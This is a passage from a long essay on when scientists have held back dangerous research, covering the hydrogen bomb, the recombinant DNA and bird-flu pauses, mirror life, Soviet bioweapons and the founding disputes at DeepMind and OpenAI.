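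The Korean War began that June, and Bethe agreed to work on the project as a consultant. He mainly wanted to settle "the argument that the H-bomb would not work", in words quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, which he wrote in 1954 and published in 1982, he explained that a proof that the bomb was impossible would have applied to the Soviets too and made both countries safer. His reason for joining was more hopeful than George's in Williams's story, since George could only slow the research down.

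For some months the calculations suggested that Teller's design might not work, which made Bethe happy. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that it would need an enormous amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen that was very hard to make. Further work by Ulam and Fermi, who was now helping despite his refusal, suggested that the reaction would die out anyway. Ulam recalled that Teller once cried at the bad news.

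Then, between January and April 1951, Ulam and Teller found a different design that looked almost certain to succeed. Bethe wrote that it surprised him about as much as the discovery of fission had surprised physicists in 1939. He assumed the Soviets could find it too, so he now worked to build the bomb first. According to *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005), he led a theoretical group and spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953. An encyclopedia entry, *Bethe, Hans*, quotes his 1968 explanation: "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would." It had seemed logical, he added, "but sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist".

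Somebody else might not have done Bethe's share of the work. A physicist on the project, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department*, could name only three senior scientists who joined full time from outside. Richard Feynman declined to join despite a long plea from his former teacher, John Wheeler. Bethe was at Los Alamos in early 1952, when the new design ran into major difficulties, though he credited the whole group with solving them.

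The earlier refusals had barely slowed the project. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), Bethe said that more people could not have sped it up between January 1950 and early 1951, because they would have spent their time on ideas that failed. So the physicists withheld their help when the project had little use for it, and several helped once there was a workable design and skilled people were scarce.

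Oppenheimer also changed his mind. He said at his security hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. He testified that the committee would never have opposed the bomb if it had seen the new design in 1949. This is hard to reconcile with the annex he signed, which condemned the weapon on moral grounds even though its signers thought it would probably work. When a lawyer asked whether the annex had opposed only a crash programme, he answered, in testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, "No. It opposed the program."

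### The tests and Bush's proposal

The first tests came quickly. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb exploded with a force of about 0.015 megatons.

| Date | Country | What it tested | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", a device the size of a house | about 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb that used some fusion, but not the new design | about 0.4 megatons |
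| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a bomb that an aircraft could carry | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first true hydrogen bomb | about 1.6 megatons |

Bravo was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Its fallout made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one man died. The protests that followed led President Eisenhower to consider halting tests, but Strauss and the Joint Chiefs talked him out of it.

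Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, had tried to stop the testing before it began. In 1952 he sat with Oppenheimer on a State Department disarmament panel that wanted the government to call off the Mike test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban all such tests. Neither side could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing one, and each could detect the other's tests from a distance. Fermi and Rabi had the same idea earlier, but now there was a deadline, because an American test would show the world that the weapon was possible.

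The panel found no support in Washington. Truman wanted to postpone the Mike test until after the presidential election to keep it out of the campaign, but advisers at the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that even this short delay would be too wasteful.

### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary, later called its proposal a missed chance to stop the hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Teller had lobbied for, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the 1949 committee had been basically correct. Bethe believed that an agreement had been possible, and that the Soviets had no choice but to follow once Truman announced the American programme.

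The Soviet record does not support that last claim. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, Igor Tamm, a leading Soviet physicist, was assigned in June 1948 to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, nineteen months before Truman's announcement. Tamm brought in his student Andrei Sakharov, who became the bomb's main designer and later a famous dissident. This early study does not prove that Stalin would have built the weapon whatever America did, because American scientists had also studied it for years before anyone decided to build it.

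Sakharov's own judgement is stronger evidence. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. By the time he wrote this, Sakharov had good reason to think badly of the Soviet leaders, but he had also worked for them. Garwin and Gottfried, who admired Bethe and worked with him for decades, accept on the strength of the memoirs that those leaders would never have considered an agreement.

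His account is stronger evidence against the majority's plan of 1949, which relied on setting an example to Stalin, than against Bush's. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after Mike, so even a modest delay would have left the decision to his successors. Their enthusiasm for the test of August 1953 is evidence against Bush's plan, but in 1963 the Soviet Union did sign a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. By then both countries had the hydrogen bomb, and the treaty let them continue testing underground.

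Bethe also suspected that Mike had helped the Soviets directly. In *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he recalled that British scientists had worked out the design from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test and had a bomb three years later. The Soviets also succeeded three years after Mike, so he thought they might have done the same with its debris. He called this a plausible theory but had no Soviet evidence for it. Soviet weapons scientists have since denied it.

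Even if the Soviets had refused or cheated, America might have lost little by finding out. Bethe considered the worst case, in which the Soviets had their 1953 bomb and the United States had no hydrogen bomb. According to published figures, which he could neither confirm nor deny, America could still have struck Soviet targets with a thousand atomic bombs of half a megaton each. He thought this was still quite a good position. A Soviet refusal would also have persuaded many reluctant American scientists to join the hydrogen bomb project.

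The main weakness in this argument is that, by Bethe's own account, the new design was a stroke of inspiration that nobody could have scheduled. If so, a country that waited for a Soviet test before starting might have spent years looking for the idea. To avoid this, Bethe suggested intensifying the theoretical work but building nothing. That would have kept America close behind if the Soviets cheated, and it seems a better plan than either the majority's renunciation or the programme Truman chose. An offer on those terms would probably have failed while Stalin was alive, but it was still worth making.

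### Staying on after losing

The committee had direct access to the government but made poor use of it. Its members went home right after their October meeting, which Rabi later regretted, while Strauss, Teller and Lawrence lobbied for the bomb. Oppenheimer dropped his plan to appeal to Truman in person after failing to persuade Acheson. Truman's secrecy order then kept the advisers from taking their case to a public that was half inclined to try negotiation first.

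When the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb lost, some of them talked of resigning. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged them not to, and they stayed. Daniel Ellsberg believed that his own father, a factory designer, was the only person who left the programme over the hydrogen bomb. His father kept his reason secret, much as Rotblat had to.

Staying gave the opponents little influence over the bomb and exposed them to suspicion. Whenever Oppenheimer raised technical doubts, the bomb's supporters suspected him of obstruction, even in 1950, when the doubts were correct. Strauss compared relying on him to putting "a commander who did not want to fight" in charge of a campaign. Truman did not reappoint him to the committee in 1952. In 1954 the Commission revoked his security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was a central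 issue. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in "hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more".

Sakharov had a similar experience in the Soviet Union. When Khrushchev announced in July 1961 that the country would resume testing after a pause, Sakharov was the only person at the meeting to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Khrushchev overruled him, and Sakharov helped prepare the tests.

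Bethe kept advising governments and later had more success, when he helped start the talks that led to the 1963 treaty. He never came to think the hydrogen bomb had been a good idea. In 1954 he called it a calamity, and in 1983 he said it had been unnecessary and "should not have been done". In 1995, aged 88, he called on scientists in every country to stop working on nuclear weapons, because individuals could still influence events "by withholding their skills".

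## Biologists who stopped, and some who did not

Bethe's 1995 appeal had a precedent in biology. In July 1974, several of the scientists who had just learned to move genes between species stopped doing some of the experiments this made possible and asked their colleagues to stop too.

The technique was recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had used it in 1973 to put foreign genes into bacteria, which copied them as they multiplied. The bacteria belonged to a species that lives in the human gut, and some biologists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread cancer genes or drug resistance. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey tumour virus because colleagues thought it too dangerous.

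### The pause of 1974

In April 1974 Berg gathered seven scientists, including James Watson, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to decide what to recommend. Eleven people, including Cohen and Boyer, signed the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, they asked researchers to hold off on experiments that involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The most recent precedent Time found for such self-policing was in 1939, when Szilárd and his friends asked physicists to stop publishing.

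Szilárd's plan failed when one group refused, but Berg's succeeded even though many scientists protested. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and describes it as "universally observed". Szilárd had been an outsider, while the letter of 1974 came from the people who were furthest ahead and had the most to lose by waiting. They also asked for much less than he had. They wanted to stop only a few kinds of experiment, and only until an international meeting could assess the hazards.

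That meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists as well as lawyers and journalists. Twenty-five years later, The Scientist called it contentious and gruelling. The participants agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to keep a few experiments off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology, turned these principles into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to get its funding. It began to relax them within a few years, as the feared hazards failed to appear. By then Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded in 1976, had made human insulin in bacteria.

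The pause lasted about seven months, and its organisers always meant it to be temporary. The danger turned out to be small, so nobody can say they prevented a disaster. But they showed that competing scientists would stop work because they suspected a danger, before anyone had been hurt.

### Bird flu, with nature as the rival

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in such work to give governments time to consider what to do.

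The pause began after the two teams had finished their experiments. In March the board changed its mind after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and by June the journals had published both in full. The pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over in countries that had settled their rules, and said that those with permission to do the work had a responsibility to public health to resume it.

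Their main defence was that nature might produce such a virus anyway, so scientists should find out what it would look like. This is the first premise of the case for building, that the technology is coming anyway, but it is a weaker argument when the competitor is evolution instead of a careless company. A company that builds first may keep a worse one from leading, but a laboratory that makes a dangerous flu strain does nothing to stop evolution from making one too. It also creates a risk that the strain will reach people through an accident or a theft. The experiment is worth that risk only if people can use the results to prepare, for example by looking for the same mutations in wild birds.

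The defenders of the research had a stronger argument, in one respect, than people who fear a human rival. A rival can be persuaded not to build, but the virus might evolve to spread between people even if the research stopped, so opposing the research could remove only the risk from the laboratory. Nobody knew how large the natural risk was. H5N1 had been infecting people since 1997 without spreading steadily among them. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, argued that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions.

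The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* recounts how, after the researchers' pause, the American government issued a series of policies on gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding such work on flu and two other viruses. In December 2017 it replaced that ban with case-by-case review. A presidential order suspended funding again in May 2025.

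In July 2026 the United States adopted a *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), which ends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The definition covers seven kinds of result when they could seriously harm society, including making an agent more transmissible and changing which species it infects. The experiments of 2011 did both. Scientists whose work has only a possibility of producing such results can still get funding after an independent review. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a list of regulated pathogens, while the new ones are based on the likely consequences of the research.

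The researchers stopped for one year. Their largest funder suspended the work, allowed it again, suspended it a second time, and then adopted a standing ban in 2026. The ban covers only work the government pays for. According to a footnote, stopping the rest would require a new law.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from the left-handed form and their DNA from the right-handed one. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, and a few biologists hoped to one day assemble a whole bacterium from them. It could have made drugs that the body is slow to break down.

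Two of those biologists, Kate Adamala and John Glass, recall in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began work on a mirror cell around 2018 and looked forward to seeing the field succeed. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities to design, build and "safely deploy" such cells, according to the Congressional Research Service.

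Scientists warned in 1992 that mirror organisms might be immune to attack from normal life (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*), but for decades nobody examined the danger thoroughly. The work that changed this began partly outside the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, started paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to research biological risks, including those of mirror life, according to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

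In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They included two Nobel laureates, several people who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and researchers from China, India, Europe and the United States. Most had doubted at first that the danger was serious. But they reasoned that mirror bacteria might escape both immune systems and natural predators, which recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules. The bacteria might infect an unusually wide range of species and spread like an invasive weed. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They wrote that nobody should make such an organism unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not serious.

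They also concluded that even a careful party could not build one safely. Safeguards might fail through evolution or human error. Even if they held, other people could copy the method and leave the safeguards out. A careful builder would then have done the hardest part of the work for a careless one, so the second premise of the case for building, that it matters who builds the thing, fails. Glass expects someone to make the argument anyway. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he imagines a drug company promising that its mirror life is completely safe and asking the public to trust it.

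Biologists could give up the project and keep most of its benefits. Chemists can already make many of the useful mirror molecules directly, and these cannot reproduce. In its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization found few foreseeable benefits in mirror life itself beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. Adamala and Glass wrote that curiosity, which had kept some of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos, was not a good enough reason to create something this dangerous.

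Some of the science is still in dispute. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington doubted that mirror bacteria would survive well. Ireland reports that simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on them, but that the evidence about immune systems is less certain. Biologists could test the effect on immune systems without making any components that would bring a mirror organism closer. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that a German government committee on biological safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings.

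### From a warning to rules

Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In February 2025 scientists met again at Asilomar, and nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee then recommended a global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not pay for such work, while Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

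Governments acted more slowly. The newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that Britain promised to work on reducing the risk, and that an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly called for rules to prevent mirror life. A six-word footnote in the American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. In November, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) still described the policy discussion as emerging, and estimated that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years.

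Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at a British think tank, told Ireland that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium. He thinks the core rule is simple, that nobody should do research that would lead directly to mirror life. Deciding what to do about earlier steps is harder. Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machinery cells use to make proteins, but others want one for manufacturing drugs. He could accept their making one if nobody ever put it into a cell. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists will want to protect their own research even if it would help someone create mirror bacteria.

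### What made stopping possible

The three pauses differed in what they cost the people who stopped.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Bird flu, 2012 | Mirror life, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups able to do it** | A few, with more joining quickly | A handful | None yet, and very few want to |
| **Money already spent** | Little, on a very new method | Years of public grants | Nearly $4 million in known US grants |
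| **Feared rival** | Other laboratories, which also paused | Evolution | None so far |
| **Safer route to the benefit** | The same work under containment | Partial and disputed | Chemical synthesis |
| **Length of the pause** | About seven months | One year | Two years so far |

The safer route seems to explain most of the difference. The gene splicers and the flu researchers still wanted to do their experiments, so they stopped only until they could agree on the conditions. The mirror biologists decided they no longer wanted the organism, so they had no reason to set an end date.

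The small size of their field also helped. Very few laboratories wanted to create mirror life, so when several of the leading ones gave up, they, unlike George, had no eager replacement waiting. They also had little money to write off. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort to speed up the creation of mirror bacteria might cost $500 million to $1 billion, and the known American grants come to less than 1% of that.

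Scientists in all three fields also depended on people who could punish them. A biologist who breaks a pause has to either hide the result or publish it and answer to colleagues, journals and funders. Governments control the work mainly through public funding, so a rich company or a secret military programme would be much harder to restrain.

Mirror life is not yet feasible, like the hydrogen bomb before Ulam and Teller found their design, so the biologists who stopped pursuing it gave up only a distant hope. Refusing will be harder if someone solves the main technical problems, or if a government comes to believe that a rival is working on it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* urges action before scientific progress or geopolitical incentives end the opportunity to prevent it.

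### How common is restraint?

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued that holding a technology back is ordinary. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, was answering people who feared AI but dismissed any attempt to slow it as hopeless. She listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value, and that people had nonetheless developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. They include:

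- nuclear energy and fracking
- genetically modified food and gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population
- the cloning and genetic editing of humans
- geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate
- new recreational drugs
- much medical research, including vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year

Human cloning is her most useful example against the claim that competition makes a technology inevitable. Cloning might give a country an advantage, yet hardly any country pursues it, even though they never explicitly agreed not to. China also imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

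Grace also thinks the economic pressure to build things is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. If people took eleven years to pursue penicillin, which few had any reason to oppose, they may be able to resist pressure to build something dangerous.

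She doubts, too, that restraint always needs a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Almost nobody eats sand, and no agreement is needed to prevent it, because people know it would do them no good. Grace makes the point with a simple game. Building costs a player 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, provided the world survives, and if it doesn't, both lose 10. Let p be the chance that building destroys everything. Then building alone is worth

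(1 − p)·10 − p·10 − 1 = 9 − 20p

which is positive only if p is below 45%. If the other player builds, staying out costs 10 whatever happens, while joining in costs 1 + 10p, so joining is better if p is below 90%. With these payoffs, each player should build regardless when the danger is below 45%, copy the other between 45% and 90%, and never build above 90%. Grace made the numbers up, as she says, and a real winner might gain far more than 10. But they show how a shared belief in a large enough danger can remove the reason to race. The mirror biologists hold a belief of that kind. The flu researchers did not, which is one reason they went back to work.

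Her list is less persuasive as evidence that people can stop a technology for good, because most of its entries are delays. Nuclear power stations and genetically modified crops exist, several countries have nuclear weapons, and recombinant DNA became an industry. Grace mostly claims only that people slowed these technologies, and she complains that others treat any delay short of forever as worthless. She is right, since the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. The biologists of 1974 used theirs to write safety rules. But someone who fears a technology that could kill everyone needs the delay to last until the technology is safe, and few of her examples show a delay lasting that long.

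Restraint can also be a mistake. Grace reports that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, and a working vaccine might have saved many lives. Some of her other examples of restraint may reflect weak demand more than caution. Grace herself wonders whether biological and chemical weapons are among her examples because they are not very useful.

### The Soviet programme

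The history of biological weapons is the strongest evidence against relying on promises. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Over the next few years the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. South Africa also ran a secret programme in the 1980s, according to Think Global Health.

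The Soviet biological weapons programme grew while Western biologists were celebrating the Asilomar conference, whose organisers had left such weapons off the agenda. Some Soviet scientists set out to use the new genetic methods to make germs more dangerous, which Berg's letter had asked researchers not to do. Peer pressure could not influence them because they worked in secret for a government that wanted the results.

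The convention provided for no inspectors, and developing biological weapons involves nothing like a hydrogen bomb test, which other countries can detect from a distance. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and outsiders argued about the cause until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

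Fear of a rival helped keep the programme going. Like the missile experts at RAND, Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrongly believed for years that he was in a race. He later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. In December 1991 he toured former weapons sites in the United States, found no programme there, and soon afterwards left for America.

A state would have less reason to want mirror bacteria than anthrax, since the bacteria might kill its own people and crops along with the enemy's. The two scientists writing in Think Global Health worry more about an extremist group that wants to do as much harm as possible. One proposal Ireland describes would ban mirror cells under the Biological Weapons Convention, but without inspectors the ban would depend on the same kind of promise that the Soviet Union broke.

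## DeepMind and OpenAI: a careful laboratory and its counterweight

The biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria had decided that hardly anyone needed such organisms. The founders of DeepMind, a London company started in 2010, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Almost everyone would want AGI if it worked, but one of the founders had already warned in print that it could end in disaster.

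Shane Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), ends with the warning that a machine far more intelligent than people would come close to having absolute power. Legg thought careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In an interview a year after the founding, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He said the chance that human-level AI would wipe out humanity within about a year of its arrival might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

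Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed video games, was drawn more by discovery. According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), he hoped to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding reality. But he believed that AI would be safest if a single group built it first. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre, which Mallaby compares to the secret camp of the Manhattan Project.

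A group with no close rival could also slow down as it neared AGI. In a 2022 DeepMind podcast, Hassabis said he had always imagined pausing at that point so that leading mathematicians and scientists could study the systems in detail and perhaps prove things about how they would behave.

The plan depends on having a lead. A laboratory two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to two years on such checks and still finish first, but a laboratory three months ahead can spend only three months. So any new competitor, however well-meaning, would leave DeepMind less time for safety than it had hoped.

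### The sale to Google

By late 2012 DeepMind needed more money, and Peter Thiel, one of its first backers, would not invest more. Hassabis disliked raising funds and began to consider selling. Facebook offered more than Google, but after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it. In January 2014 Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk may have helped bring about the sale to Google, since he had boasted of his investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder.

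DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google on the condition that Google keep the technology out of military use and set up an independent ethics board. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a critical essay from July 2026, reproduces a timeline by Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher. Kirsch writes that the board held one informal meeting, in 2015, and that Google then effectively abandoned it. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended that meeting, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and both later backed OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed because they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard.

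For years afterwards the founders tried to negotiate a legal structure that would limit Google's control, an effort known as Project Mario. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. The founders had given up most of their bargaining power when they sold. Google owned the company and the computers it depended on, so they could threaten little except to leave.

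Hassabis came to think the effort had been misdirected. In remarks that Kirsch quotes, he said he had wanted to take the energy from "the trustless negotiation" and "put it into creating real trust", and that "Safety isn't about governance structures." OpenAI's history partly supports him, since its founders built a much more elaborate structure and it did not hold. But a promise that depends on trust may also fail if the owner's goals change.

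In 2018 Google's principles ruled out AI for weapons and surveillance, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google dropped those exclusions in 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The contract forbids autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight (IBTimes UK, 2026, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*), but it gives Google no veto over lawful uses.

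More than 250 DeepMind employees had signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to resist such a deal, and the researcher who organised it later resigned. Hassabis said that DeepMind's principles had not changed. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* rejects this claim, but allows that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, may have overruled him. If so, Hassabis could not steer Google from the inside on an issue he had made a condition of joining.

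In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up running DeepMind and became its chairman. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next. He had once imagined slowing down when AGI was this close. In another memo, Pichai called on the company to "accelerate all this work".

### "Someone other than Google"

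On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Musk the email that led to OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes it with many later messages between the founders. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether it was "possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

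Altman dismissed opposition after asking only whether anyone could stop AI altogether. He didn't consider the more realistic aim of delaying it, or what people could do with the extra years. He also left out most of the case for building, since he didn't claim in the email that the new group would be more careful than Google or explain what Google would do wrong. Frisch and Peierls had at least explained why a German bomb would be worse than a British one.

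Altman then proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn start-up-style pay if the project succeeded. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when it was unclear what would be good for the world. Altman thought that making the researchers' financial rewards independent of what they built would remove some of the conflict of interest.

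Altman also promised to support all regulation, and he and Musk were already discussing a public letter about it. But Altman wanted to release the letter after the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. He planned to say that building AI had made him think about what constraints the world needed. The delay may have been good tactics, but it meant that the founders put off asking for limits until they were competing to build AI themselves.

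Musk's motives were partly personal. He says that he and Page argued late one night at a party about whether AI might replace humanity, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for caring whether humanity or AI survived. Musk has cited this argument as a reason for founding OpenAI. His account relies on his own memory of a quarrel with a former friend, and it leaves out his failed bid for DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year after the bid, and that he wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't.

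Musk's fear seems to have been sincere. In February 2016 he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. He guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating such a mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and he wanted OpenAI to have a strong sense of urgency.

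The missile experts at RAND had followed a similar rule and misjudged their rival. Musk had better reason for concern, because DeepMind was trying to build AGI and said so. But he was wrong about how soon it might succeed, and a mistake about timing can do the same damage as a mistake about whether a rival exists, because either gives a careful party a reason to hurry.

### How open OpenAI meant to be

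OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit. In its launch statement, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), it said AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Greg Brockman, one of the founders, explained the thinking to a magazine fact-checker a few months later, saying that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

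Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk received an email warning that releasing AI openly was a mistake. The published copy hides the sender's name, but readers generally take him to be Hassabis. He wrote that openness would not "magically solve the safety problem" and that there were good arguments that it would increase the danger to the world.

Musk passed the email to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, answered within the hour. He accepted that openness would be dangerous if AI improved very suddenly and a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one, because someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could then use the published work. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing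 everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes".

Critics are often too harsh, citing this email as proof that the founders never meant what they said about openness. An early OpenAI mission page said that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and Brockman told the fact-checker much the same. But outsiders would not have guessed that OpenAI published everything partly to recruit researchers. Google and Facebook could pay them far more, and openness helped OpenAI compete.

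### Billions of dollars, and who would control them

The founders had trouble with money from the start. Musk thought they should announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would look hopeless next to Google, and he promised to cover whatever others did not. He eventually contributed $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

In 2017 OpenAI's researchers concluded that even a billion dollars would not be enough. The program they were training to play the video game Dota 2 kept improving as they gave it more computing power. Sutskever told Musk in June that a laboratory now needed between 10 and 100 times more computing hardware than before to be competitive. He explained that universities had been able to keep up with companies until recently, because a large cluster of machines had mainly let a company run more experiments at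 once. Now a large cluster could run a single experiment a hundred times bigger.

In July he wrote that they could probably build AGI with less than $10 billion in hardware, and that spending would have to grow exponentially every year. He said OpenAI would need the best results in the field each year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought there was a real chance of AGI within six to eight years. He also expected robotics to be solved within three years, but it wasn't.

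This finding undermined the original design. The founders had set up a non-profit to be free of financial pressure, but they also believed they had to lead, and leading now cost more than donors seemed likely to give. They looked for investors rather than leave the race to work on safety research or policy, which a non-profit could have afforded. In a history published during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI (2024) says that it and Musk agreed on a for-profit company in the summer of 2017. OpenAI chose what to include, but the emails it prints support the point. That July, Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and suggested that the plans might be "another reason to change course".

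The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence on the board to shrink to about a quarter as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly because they all feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and argued that it made no sense to create one for Musk. In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

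They also criticised themselves, admitting that they had not pressed Musk about control because they had been thinking about what their shares would be worth in two or three years. George, in Williams's story, only had to compare himself with one zealous chemist, whereas by 2017, less than two years after OpenAI began, its founders each had reasons to doubt the others, even before any of them had much to gain.

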